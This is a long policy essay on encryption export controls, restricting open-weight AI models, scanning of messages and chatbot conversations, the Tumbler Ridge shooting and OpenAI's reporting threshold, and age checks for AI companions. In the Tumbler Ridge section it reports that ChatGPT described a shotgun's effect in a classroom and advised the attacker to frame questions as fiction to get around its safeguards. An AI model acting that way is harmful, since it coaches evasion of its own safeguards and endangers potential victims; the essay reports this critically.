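When two people made a call, their telephones agreed on a temporary key for the conversation. The chip then encrypted that key with its own secret key and sent the result with the call, in a short block of data that also identified the chip. Police who tapped the line could read the chip's identity from the block. With legal authority, they could get both halves of the chip's secret key, decrypt the temporary key and listen.

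For this to work, the receiving telephone had to reject any call without a genuine block. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the telephone checked the block with a code of only 16 bits. A caller could generate random blocks until one passed, which took tens of thousands of tries and about 42 minutes on average. The call would then be encrypted with the government's strong method, but the block would be useless to the police.

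Blaze's trick was too slow for everyday calls, and a better check could have blocked it. The more basic weakness was that nobody had to buy a Clipper phone. Criminals could use PGP, and law-abiding customers didn't want to pay for a device whose keys were stored in two government databases that a spy or a corrupt official might copy. Few people bought one, and the administration gave up on the chip. Two decades later, people argued over the same question of access when they debated scanning encrypted messages.

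### Two lawsuits and the retreat of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. It held that programmers express ideas in source code, the human-readable form of a program, and that officials could not demand a licence before publication without much stronger safeguards.

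The Ninth Circuit withdrew its panel opinion in *Bernstein* a few months after issuing it so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. The government then changed its rules, so they never heard it. People often cite *Bernstein* as settling that code is speech, but *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is the firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website, and the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It also said that the government may have more room to regulate code because of what the code does, and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

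In January 2000 the Commerce Department, which had taken over encryption export controls from the State Department, allowed companies to export ordinary retail encryption of any strength after a single technical review. People who published source code on the internet only had to notify the government. The lawsuits and software companies that were losing sales to foreign rivals both contributed to this change, but it isn't possible to say how much each mattered.

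### The bill arrives in 2015

Many web servers kept supporting the weak export versions after the export rules ended, so that old browsers would still work. In 2015, researchers discovered two ways to force modern browsers to use the weak versions.

In the FREAK attack, published in March, an attacker between a browser and a website altered their opening messages so that the website offered a 512-bit export key. Flawed browsers accepted the key even though they hadn't asked for it. The attacker could then break it in about seven and a half hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. In the researchers' first scan of the internet, 36.7% of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates would offer such a key.

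Logjam, published in May, exploited a different export-grade method. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) found that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. After a week of calculations for that number, an attacker could break individual connections in about a minute each. Among the million most popular websites, this exposed 7% of those that used secure connections.

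Both studies measured how many systems were vulnerable, and neither showed that criminals had exploited the weakness. Sloppy programming was also to blame, especially in FREAK, but nobody would have built the weak modes without the export rules. Those rules were meant to let American spies read foreign messages, and the weak modes still put Americans' bank accounts at risk 15 years after the government dropped the policy.

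### How far the comparison holds

Once published, open weights resemble PGP in the ways that matter most. Foreign developers make them, copying them is free, and a rule against them would restrict only people who obey the law, since others could get a copy from someone they know. Anyone who proposes to recall a published model should explain why that would work better than the attempt to restrict PGP.

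Before publication, a frontier AI model is generally easier to restrict than encryption software was. Zimmermann wrote PGP at home, using mathematics found in library books. Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips, so a government has a chance to act while the model is still in one company's data centre. Even after publication, running the largest open models takes hardware that few households own. R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters, which fill about 671 gigabytes of memory at eight bits each. But smaller models keep improving and anyone can rent bigger machines, so the need for such hardware limits what people do at home today more than what they will do in a few years.

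AI models also become dated quickly, whereas a 1997 copy of PGP still gave good protection years later. A government that stopped new model releases would therefore achieve something even if every old copy survived.

Encryption is also mainly defensive. Weakening it hurt the people who relied on it, as the FREAK and Logjam attacks showed. Restricting a model that writes software exploits might hurt defenders who would have used it to find their own flaws, but it could also protect a hospital that never uses AI. So the history of encryption is a good argument against rules on copying, but it doesn't justify rejecting every control on dangerous models.

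### Are weights speech?

American courts haven't ruled on whether the First Amendment protects model weights. *Junger* is weaker support for protecting them than it seems. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because programmers read it to learn from one another, and nobody reads 32 billion weights that way. Training also sets the weights automatically, so nobody chose them to convey an idea.

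However, researchers publish weights so that colleagues can examine and build on them, much as Junger wanted to use code to teach. A model also contains a great deal of compressed information, and Americans have a right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda. If weights count as information, a register of people who download Chinese models would look uncomfortably similar to that requirement.

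Courts will most likely give model weights partial protection as speech. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking films on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. A ban on publishing weights that help people build biological weapons could survive on that reasoning, but a ban that depended on a model's opinions, such as its answers about Taiwan, would be much harder to defend.

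In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. The justices relied on the danger that China would collect data on the app's 170 million American users. Congress could use the same argument against DeepSeek's hosted service. The argument would be weak against R1's weights, which send nothing to China when an American runs them at home, so a court would want another reason for restricting them.

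### Taking out the hacking lessons first

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit a model's abilities without imposing rules on users or recording what they do. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, and said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to attack computer systems. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) linked the decision to growing fears about AI-powered hacking. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before it released the weights, so every copy has the same limit, including renamed and offline copies.

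Moonshot's removal of hacking skills from Kimi K3.1 Pro had a modest effect. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Its predecessor had scored 33%. The released model failed twice as often as it would have without the removal, but it kept about five-sixths of its improvement over the predecessor.

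Hacking may be an especially hard skill to remove this way, because skill with software often carries over to breaking it, and Moonshot was selling this model on its ability to write code. Biology may be easier, because a model is less likely to derive a rare laboratory method that was missing from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text relevant to biological weapons. The models did as well as before on unrelated subjects, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the knowledge, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. They could still use the dangerous information when it was supplied in a prompt, so a user with a good search tool could get around part of the filter. The models were also far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it is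 uncertain how well filtering works on the models that governments worry about.

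## Scanning private messages and chatbot conversations

Filtering a model's training data limits every copy of the model, but most rules against sharing or using illegal material still depend on someone, usually a company, checking what people send, store and type. The police normally need a warrant to open one person's messages, whereas a messaging service or chatbot provider can use software to scan every user's messages.

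### How the scans work

Most scanning for CSAM happens on a company's servers. When a user uploads a picture, the service can check it with hash matching or a classifier. Grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, often involves no image. Software then has to classify the text, and an uncle's affectionate message can look much like a groomer's first one.

These methods don't work on end-to-end encrypted messages, because only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so the server can't read the messages. Client-side scanning gets around this without breaking the encryption, by checking pictures on the phone before the app encrypts them. The app computes a picture's hash, compares it with a list and sends an alert if it finds a match.

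Apple planned something similar. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photographs on their way to iCloud, its online storage service, and that no employee would look at anything until an account had about 30 matches. Within weeks, researchers had found an early version of the hashing program in the phone's software and produced different pictures with the same hash. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022.

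American companies must report the CSAM they find to the national clearinghouse, as Meta did in Anderegg's case. The same statute does not require them to search for it, so a company that doesn't search has little to report.

### Ten billion messages

Wrongly flagged messages can overwhelm a large messaging service. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people send 10 billion messages a day, of which 10,000 (one in a million) are illegal. A classifier that catches 90% of the illegal messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones would find 9,000 illegal messages and flag about 10 million innocent ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. If each flag took 30 seconds to review, the service would need more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour days, and they would spend nearly all their time reading harmless messages.

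To make half of the flags correct, engineers would have to reduce false alarms from one in 1,000 to about one in 1.1 million without missing any more illegal messages.

Hash matching changes the result because false matches are much rarer. Assume, again for illustration, that half of the illegal messages contain known files, that the software finds 90% of those, and that it wrongly matches one innocent message in a billion. The service gets 4,500 correct matches and ten wrong ones. It also misses 5,500 illegal messages, including every new picture.

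| Illustrative method | Illegal messages found | Illegal messages missed | Innocent messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on all 10 billion messages | 9,000 | 1,000 | About 10 million | 0.09% |
| Hash matching on all messages | 4,500 | 5,500 | 10 | 99.8% |
| Two classifiers that must agree | 8,100 | 1,900 | About 10,000 | 45% |
| Classifier on suspects' messages only (1 million messages, one in 1,000 illegal) | 900 | 9,100 | About 1,000 | 47% |

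The result for two classifiers is optimistic because it assumes their mistakes are unrelated. Both might well wrongly flag a family's beach photographs. The last row uses the same classifier as the first, but its flags are correct far more often because illegal messages are more common among suspects.

Germany's federal police received about 206,000 reports from the American clearinghouse in 2024 and judged nearly half of them irrelevant under German criminal law. The police therefore received private material from many people whose reported conduct was not a crime. Official figures like these don't show the software's false-alarm rate, because some reports may begin with a user's complaint and some material is illegal in America but not in Germany. They also don't show how much the scans missed.

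### Europe's temporary permission and its unfinished law

European privacy law generally protects messages from inspection by the companies that carry them, so they need an exemption to scan messages. The previous exemption was due to lapse in April 2026, and the EU adopted a replacement in July. The replacement allows voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028 but does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a summary of the negotiations. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) gives WhatsApp and Signal as examples of apps that the scanning regime still does not cover.

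The European Parliament had earlier refused to continue the exemption without judicial review. According to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*, it later accepted that court approval would be hard to impose on voluntary scanning and asked only that encrypted messages be excluded.

The permanent law is still under negotiation. The Commission proposed it in 2022 as the Regulation to Prevent and Combat Child Sexual Abuse, widely known as Chat Control. The original proposal included scanning encrypted messages. By June 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude them, but that could change before the text is final.

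The main dispute now is over what companies may search for and whose messages they may search. At least nine governments want to let companies search voluntarily for known images, new images and grooming, according to a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require approval in advance. France and Hungary insist on including grooming.

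Parliament's version would produce very few false alarms, because it applies hash matching to a small group of suspects. But it would do little about abusers whom nobody suspects yet, and police often get their first lead from voluntary scanning. The governments' version could find these abusers, but it would run classifiers over millions of innocent conversations. Allowing hash matching on all unencrypted messages and requiring a judge's approval for classifiers would keep much of the benefit of both versions, though this doesn't quite match either side's reported position.

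A separate proposal would let authorities order a service to scan. Parliament could accept these detection orders too, provided they target specific people and come with safeguards.

The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a negotiating mandate on 2 December, and the next session with Parliament is scheduled for 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption continues until April 2028, so neither side has to give way immediately.

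### Children's safety and everybody's phones

According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, the Internet Watch Foundation defended matching known images in November 2025 as an effective method that respects privacy and that companies already use. This is largely convincing for unencrypted services. A victim's pictures can circulate for years, and hash matching finds copies without anyone having to look through everyone's photographs.

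But child-rights groups want to go further. In December 2025 Eurochild, a children's rights network, quoted a coalition that wants a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming. A new photograph of abuse isn't on any list of known images, and finding it could lead the police to a child who is still in danger. That is the best reason for using classifiers despite their errors. However, the foundation's point about known images doesn't resolve the worry about false alarms from classifiers, which produce many more of them.

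Some of the governments' evidence is weaker. Spain's representative told the other governments that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If the organisations could find them without access to private messages, TikTok presumably could have too. The Commission's representative argued more convincingly that legal uncertainty keeps some companies from searching at scale across the EU.

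Security researchers object most strongly to scanning on the user's own device. In a 2021 paper, a group of them argued that it amounts in practice to bulk interception spread across every device. Users can't check which pictures the scanner looks for, because its list contains only hashes, which are numbers computed from the pictures, and publishing the pictures themselves would be illegal. A government that wanted to know who was sharing a protest leaflet would only need to get the leaflet's hash added to the list.

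Supporters can reply that an independent charity could keep the list and a court could audit it. That might be adequate in a country with independent courts, but the same app also runs in countries without them. Supporters can also point out that offenders will move to encrypted apps if those are exempt, and some surely will. But a determined offender could also avoid client-side scanning by using a modified app, much as people kept using PGP, while everyone else's phone continued to scan.

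The researchers' argument is weaker for messages on ordinary servers, because the company can already read them. The remaining question is whether scanning them is proportionate. The Greens' lead negotiator in Parliament argues that courts would strike down provisions allowing mass surveillance. A representative of the German civil society group Digitale Gesellschaft says that even the Commission's assessment of voluntary scanning reaches no clear conclusion on whether mass scanning is proportionate. The lack of a clear conclusion after years of scanning is a poor basis for making the permission permanent, though it doesn't show that scanning fails.

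India relies on tracing instead. Under its 2021 rules, a court or an authorised official can order a large messaging service to identify who first sent a particular message, without disclosing the content. Such orders are allowed only for serious offences and only when less intrusive methods are inadequate. Tracing intrudes on fewer people at the moment of the search, but the service must build the means to trace every message so that it can trace any one on request.

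### When a company searches for the state

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the American government, so a court can normally admit evidence that a company finds on its own initiative. In 2018, Dropbox reported Adam Blocker to the clearinghouse for sharing CSAM. The FBI got a warrant and found more, and he is serving ten years in prison. Blocker tried to show that Dropbox had been working for the state. He pointed out that the company had promised to report such material, and that the clearinghouse had agreed in return to supply software to help detect it.

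Easterbrook (2026), in *United States v. Adam Blocker*, doubted that this made Dropbox an arm of the government. FedEx routinely tells federal agents about drugs it finds, and courts still treat its searches as private. Dropbox also had a commercial reason to keep abuse images off its service. But the Seventh Circuit left the point open and ruled against Blocker because he had accepted terms of service that allowed Dropbox to inspect his files and disclose illegal ones.

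Three other federal appeals courts have held that similar terms are not enough, partly because the terms provide only that a company *may* look. Easterbrook replied that permission to search a house is still permission, even if the police never use it. That is sound as contract law, but Ifrah Law's *Conviction by Clickwrap* criticises the opinion for treating consent much more briefly than courts do in civil disputes over online terms. It is odd for a court to examine consent less carefully in a criminal case, where the result can be a decade in prison.

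Even if the company's own scan is lawful, the police may need a warrant to look at more than the company did. In *United States v. Lowers* (2026), a Google employee viewed 31 of a user's files, and the police then opened others without a warrant. The Fourth Circuit held that the police search violated the Fourth Amendment, but it allowed the evidence later found at the user's home. The law firm ZwillGen concludes that when a provider's terms let it access a user's files, the police do not gain the same right.

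Wisconsin's Supreme Court was more permissive about a video that Snapchat had flagged. It allowed the video as evidence even though state investigators, the first people to watch it, had no warrant, Courthouse News reported. *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Snapchat found the video by hash matching and that Wisconsin urged the US Supreme Court in June 2026 not to take the case.

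The case for requiring a warrant before police open a flagged file is much stronger when the flag came from a classifier than when it came from a reliable hash match. Police learn little by watching a video that a hash match has already identified, but a classifier's flag is only a guess, and the officer who opens the file may be the first person to discover that it shows somebody's lawful private life.

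The Supreme Court has since strengthened privacy in data that companies hold. In *Chatrie v. United States*, police investigating a Virginia robbery had used a warrant to make Google list the phones within 150 metres of a credit union. They narrowed the initial 19 devices to three, including Okello Chatrie's. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three that obtaining such location data is a search, even though Chatrie had chosen to let Google collect it. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and that a similar dispute could arise over warrants for everyone who typed a particular search term. A warrant for every ChatGPT user who asked about a certain poison would raise the same problem.

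According to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026), the Supreme Court majority compared location records with emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even on Google's servers. Chatbot conversations seem at least as personal, so the police will probably need a warrant for those too. They would then gain much less by asking the provider for a conversation instead of searching the user's laptop.

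*Chatrie* weakens the reasoning in *Blocker* more than the result. The Supreme Court was unwilling to treat accepting an app's terms as giving up constitutional protection, which is hard to reconcile with the Seventh Circuit's view of consent. But the police in *Chatrie* demanded the data from Google, whereas Dropbox looked of its own accord, and another court could uphold Blocker's conviction for that reason alone. Wisconsin State Public Defenders, discussing both cases, left open whether *Chatrie* would apply to files that people upload deliberately. Blocker had until 2 October to ask the Supreme Court for review, according to its docket in *Adam Blocker, Applicant v. United States* (2026).

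Congress therefore has a reason not to require scanning. A company that searched because a statute required it would look much more like a government agent, and defendants could ask courts to throw out what it found.

### What OpenAI looks for

The provider of a hosted chatbot can read conversations even when the connection is encrypted, so it can check them for illegal requests and for lawful ones that break its own rules.

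OpenAI uses classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists to find possible violations, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Flagged conversations can go to human reviewers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that reviewers assessing possible violence read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time, because a single message may seem harmless. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a more thorough investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against a ban.

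When users threaten suicide, OpenAI directs them to crisis lines and, to respect their privacy, does not automatically tell the police, according to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. In rare cases it may alert a teenager's parents through linked accounts.

Many people were furious when OpenAI described its reports to the police in a 2025 blog post, according to Futurism journalist Al-Sibai. Their anger is understandable, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend. A novelist, a frightened spouse and a would-be murderer might all ask how long a poison takes to work, and a reviewer may have to read pages of private conversation to tell which one is asking.

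Governments can also request conversations. Under a policy in force since January 2026, OpenAI discloses user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026).

### The account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

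In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described how the company had handled the attacker's account (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to refer it to the police. They saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had also used a second account.

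Accounts differ on who decided not to alert the authorities. About a dozen employees debated whether to do so and decided against it, according to Fortune's (2026) summary of a Wall Street Journal report. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September. Citing whistleblowers, the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that people who were at the school had filed thirty complaints earlier that month, accusing executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety. No court has ruled on these allegations.

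Altman has said he is "deeply sorry" that OpenAI did not alert the police, DW reported. His apology doesn't establish that the reviewers broke the company's rules at the time. The conversations would be the best evidence, but the province says OpenAI has refused to share them (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has a legitimate interest in not handing conversations to every government that asks, but here the user is dead and the refusal also shields the company from scrutiny, so a court should decide what the province may see.

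ChatGPT could have refused to help her without intruding on anyone's privacy. According to the Canadian Press report *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), the American magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and had advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. If that is accurate, the model failed before any reviewer had to decide whether to call the police.

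### Lowering the threshold

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, so a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted the company to go further and reconsider every message it had flagged in the past year.

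Reporting far more people would subject many harmless users to police investigation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company bans 10,000 users a year for talking about violence and that five of them will go on to attack somebody. If it reported every ban, the police would have to look into 9,995 people who were never going to hurt anyone. OpenAI has argued that an unexpected visit from the police can be distressing. After eight murders, many people would still accept some of those visits. A sensible threshold for reporting depends on how well reviewers can identify the dangerous users. OpenAI should publish how many accounts it refers to the police and how many referrals turn out to be justified, so that others can judge how well its reviewers do this.

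*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) likewise favours openness over a general push for more reports. Without a law, though, the company still chooses its threshold for reporting. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for a national threshold after the shooting. By April, Canada's AI safety institute had access to OpenAI's protocols and was preparing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

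Canada's Bill C-34, which was not yet law in late September, would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence. In *Bill C-34* (2026), Department of Justice Canada acknowledges that the bill engages the constitutional right against unreasonable searches. If a company can be liable for missing a killer but not for reporting an innocent user, it will report many innocent users, such as novelists writing about violence.

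Some proposals after the shooting would restrict who can use chatbots. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, objects that this doesn't settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour by a user of any age. Such restrictions also wouldn't be easy to enforce, because a company can't reliably keep a person out unless it knows who is signing up. OpenAI had built a system to catch banned users who return, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account.

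## Age and identity checks for AI services

A law that bars children from a service affects everyone who uses it, because the company must ask adults for proof of age as well. Legislators are now writing such laws for AI companions, which are chatbots that act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character.

### The GUARD Act

Senator Hawley, whose bill on Chinese AI might punish people for downloading it, also introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18. A month earlier, a Senate subcommittee heard from Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after using the companion app Character.AI, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site.

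The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). The bill has been before the full Senate since 11 May, apparently without a vote, and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Hawley was hoping to pass a different child-safety bill, which would help victims sue platforms, with the annual defence bill in mid-November (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

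Hawley's original GUARD Act required an account and an age check for every AI chatbot. The committee's amended text, published as the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), requires them only for companions. Its definition of a companion is still broad, covering a chatbot that simulates an emotional interaction and engages with "emotional disclosures from the user". If a man tells a general-purpose chatbot about his divorce and it replies sympathetically, a court could decide that he was talking to a companion. A cautious company might therefore check everyone's age anyway.

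The GUARD Act would take effect 180 days after enactment. Companies would then have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult, and repeat the check periodically. Each violation could cost a company up to $250,000. A child who got past the check would commit no offence, and parents could not consent on a child's behalf. Mullin (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects to a related bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, and the complaint in that title fits the GUARD Act at least as well.

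The bill forbids companies to sell or share age-check data. They may keep it only as long as "reasonably necessary" to verify age or "maintain compliance". That last phrase weakens the protection, because a company that risks a $250,000 penalty has good reason to keep proof of every check for years.

### Rules in Australia, California and New York

Australia already has a narrower rule. Since 9 March 2026, companies whose companion chatbots can generate sexually explicit, highly violent or self-harm material have had to confirm that users are adults before giving them access to it. Companies can check at login or only when somebody asks for such material, according to *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*, a press release from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. They can avoid the checks by preventing their chatbots from producing the material.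 A 15-year-old can therefore keep using an affectionate chatbot, and an adult who never asks for such material may never have to prove their age.

According to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes* (2026), a tick-box is not enough to check a user's age, but companies don't have to ask for government identification. Breaching a direction to comply can cost a company up to A$49.5 million. Similar duties for search engines and app stores followed in June and September.

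On 25 November Australia's parliament also passed a law giving technology companies a general duty to prevent harm (Children of the Digital Age, 2026, *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm*). According to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*, the lower house had expanded the harms the bill covers to include chatbots that simulate intimacy and encourage dependence, but had not forbidden children to use chatbots.

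California lets companies choose between determining every user's age and giving everyone the protections meant for children, as Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law*. Those protections, most of which start in July 2027, include switching off the chatbot's long-term memory by default. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, forbids twelve kinds of feature, including flattery and claims to have human emotions, unless the company has checked that the user is an adult. A company could comply without asking anyone's age by removing those features for everyone.

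New York also protects people who do take an age check, with a much better rule than the GUARD Act's. Companies must offer at least one method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and they must normally delete the information immediately afterwards, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026).

The list of features is harder to defend. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). An AI tutor that tells a pupil "great question" could violate the ban on flattery. The Business Council of New York State argued in May that the bill as then drafted would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face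 New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

### How the checks work

To check an identity document, a company or its contractor asks the user to photograph a passport or driving licence. Software reads the birth date and looks for signs of forgery. The user then takes a selfie, which the software compares with the photograph on the document. Users often have to turn their head while taking the selfie to show that they are not holding up a picture.

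Face-based age estimation doesn't require a document. Engineers train a program on pictures of people whose ages they know, and it learns to estimate age from features such as skin texture and face shape. The user looks into a camera, the program estimates their age, and the service compares the estimate with a threshold. This doesn't require identifying the person, and the phone can analyze the picture without sending it anywhere.

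Other companies already know many people's ages. A user can log in to their bank and let it confirm that they are over 18 without revealing their birth date. British mobile networks block adult websites until a customer proves their age, so an age-check firm can send a code to someone's phone and ask the network whether the block is off. Either method shows that the account holder is an adult, but a child may be using the phone.

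A cryptographic proof of age reveals the least about the user. Suppose Maria, who is 41, wants to use a companion app. A public authority checks her passport once and puts a digital credential on her phone, signed with the authority's secret key. When she opens the app, the service sends her phone a new random number. Her phone uses that number to compute a proof that it holds a validly signed credential and that the birth date in it is at least 18 years ago. Because the number is different each time, nobody can reuse an old proof. The service checks the proof with the authority's public key. It learns that she is old enough, and usually which authority issued the credential, but not her name or birth date. With a zero-knowledge proof, the strongest version, it also can't recognise her on her next visit.

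| Method | What the AI company needs to learn | What others can learn | An easy way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document | That the user is an adult, if a contractor does the check | The contractor sees the name, birth date and face | A borrowed document and a similar face |
| Face estimate | A pass or a fail | The contractor sees the face, unless the phone does the analysis | Another person's face |
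| Bank or phone record | A pass or a fail | The bank or network learns of the check, and perhaps which service asked | A parent's account |
| Cryptographic proof | A pass or a fail | The issuer knows who has a credential, but not where they use it | A borrowed, unlocked phone |

If cryptographic proofs are so private that a service can't tell two users apart, the service can't easily notice one adult supplying proofs to a thousand teenagers. Issuers can make such sharing harder by limiting how many proofs a phone may produce. Users also need an acceptable identity document to get the credential.

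California plans to rely partly on a simpler method, in which a phone's operating system asks for the user's age during setup and tells each app the user's age bracket. This reveals little personal information, but nobody has to prove the age is true. The GUARD Act would accept an age signal from a device only if it came from verified identification.

### Errors and leaks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six age-estimation programs in 2024 and reported that the average error on visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces.

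If the errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely to be too high or too low, software with an average error of three years would judge about 40% of people who had just turned 17 to be 18 or over. Companies therefore often set the threshold higher, at 25 for example, and ask anyone who seems younger for another proof of age. On the same assumptions, only about 2% of those 17-year-olds would pass, but 78% of 22-year-olds and 10% of 30-year-olds would have to prove their age through a more intrusive check.

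Yoti, a British company that sells the technology, reports a better result, saying it estimated 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds to be under 25. In an Australian government trial in 2025, software that checked for a minimum age of 16 wrongly rejected 8.5% of 16-year-olds and 2.6% of 17-year-olds.

Identity documents are more reliable but much more dangerous to store. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attacker might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a customer-service contractor that used them to review age appeals. A few months earlier Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated, exposed about 13,000 selfies and identity photographs submitted for verification, although it had promised in its privacy policy to delete them. A similar leak from a companion app could link someone's passport to their romantic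 conversations.

Legal duties to delete data help only if regulators inspect the companies. The Australian trial found that some age-check firms were building tools to let investigators retrace a person's checks, apparently because they expected regulators to want this.

### What *Paxton* settles

American adults have a constitutional right to see some material that a state may keep from children, so age checks raise a First Amendment question. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors.

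The dispute was mainly about how closely judges should examine such laws. Under strict scrutiny, a state must choose the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling aim. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, applied a more lenient test called intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that Texas may keep such material from children, that this power includes asking for proof of age, and that the burden on adults is only incidental. Justice Kagan dissented because she thought Texas should have to show that no less restrictive method would work as well.

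*Paxton* gives fairly strong support to requiring an age check before a chatbot engages in explicit sexual role-play. It gives much less support to the GUARD Act's ban on companions, because most conversations with a friendly chatbot are not obscene even for a child. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that states have no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. In August 2025 the Court let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a lawsuit continued, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

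A chatbot's replies may not count as speech, which would make companion chatbots easier to restrict. In Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge said in May 2025 that she was not prepared to treat them as speech at that stage. The parties later settled, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

### Do the checks keep children out?

Most companion services did little to check ages until a regulator questioned them. In October 2025 eSafety formally questioned Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, and found that none had meaningful age checks. Character.AI then introduced checks in Australia and removed chat for users under 18, while Chub AI withdrew from the country. Chai began to charge for chats, which deters some children but isn't an age check, and Nomi promised improvements. These changes are good evidence that companies respond to regulators, but they don't show how many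 children stopped using companions. eSafety estimated from a survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 that about 200,000 children had used one, and repeating the survey would help to find out.

Research on pornography websites gives a reason to expect that people will evade age checks on AI services. Lang and colleagues (2025) studied Google searches in American states that had introduced age checks for pornography. Searches for the largest website that complied fell by 51%, while searches for a large rival that did not comply rose by 48%. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another state, rose by 24%. The study measured searches rather than visits and couldn't separate children from adults, but the pattern suggests that many people moved to websites with fewer safeguards. A teenager who loses access to Character.AI can look for an obscure foreign service or run an open-weight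 model at home, which requires no proof of age.

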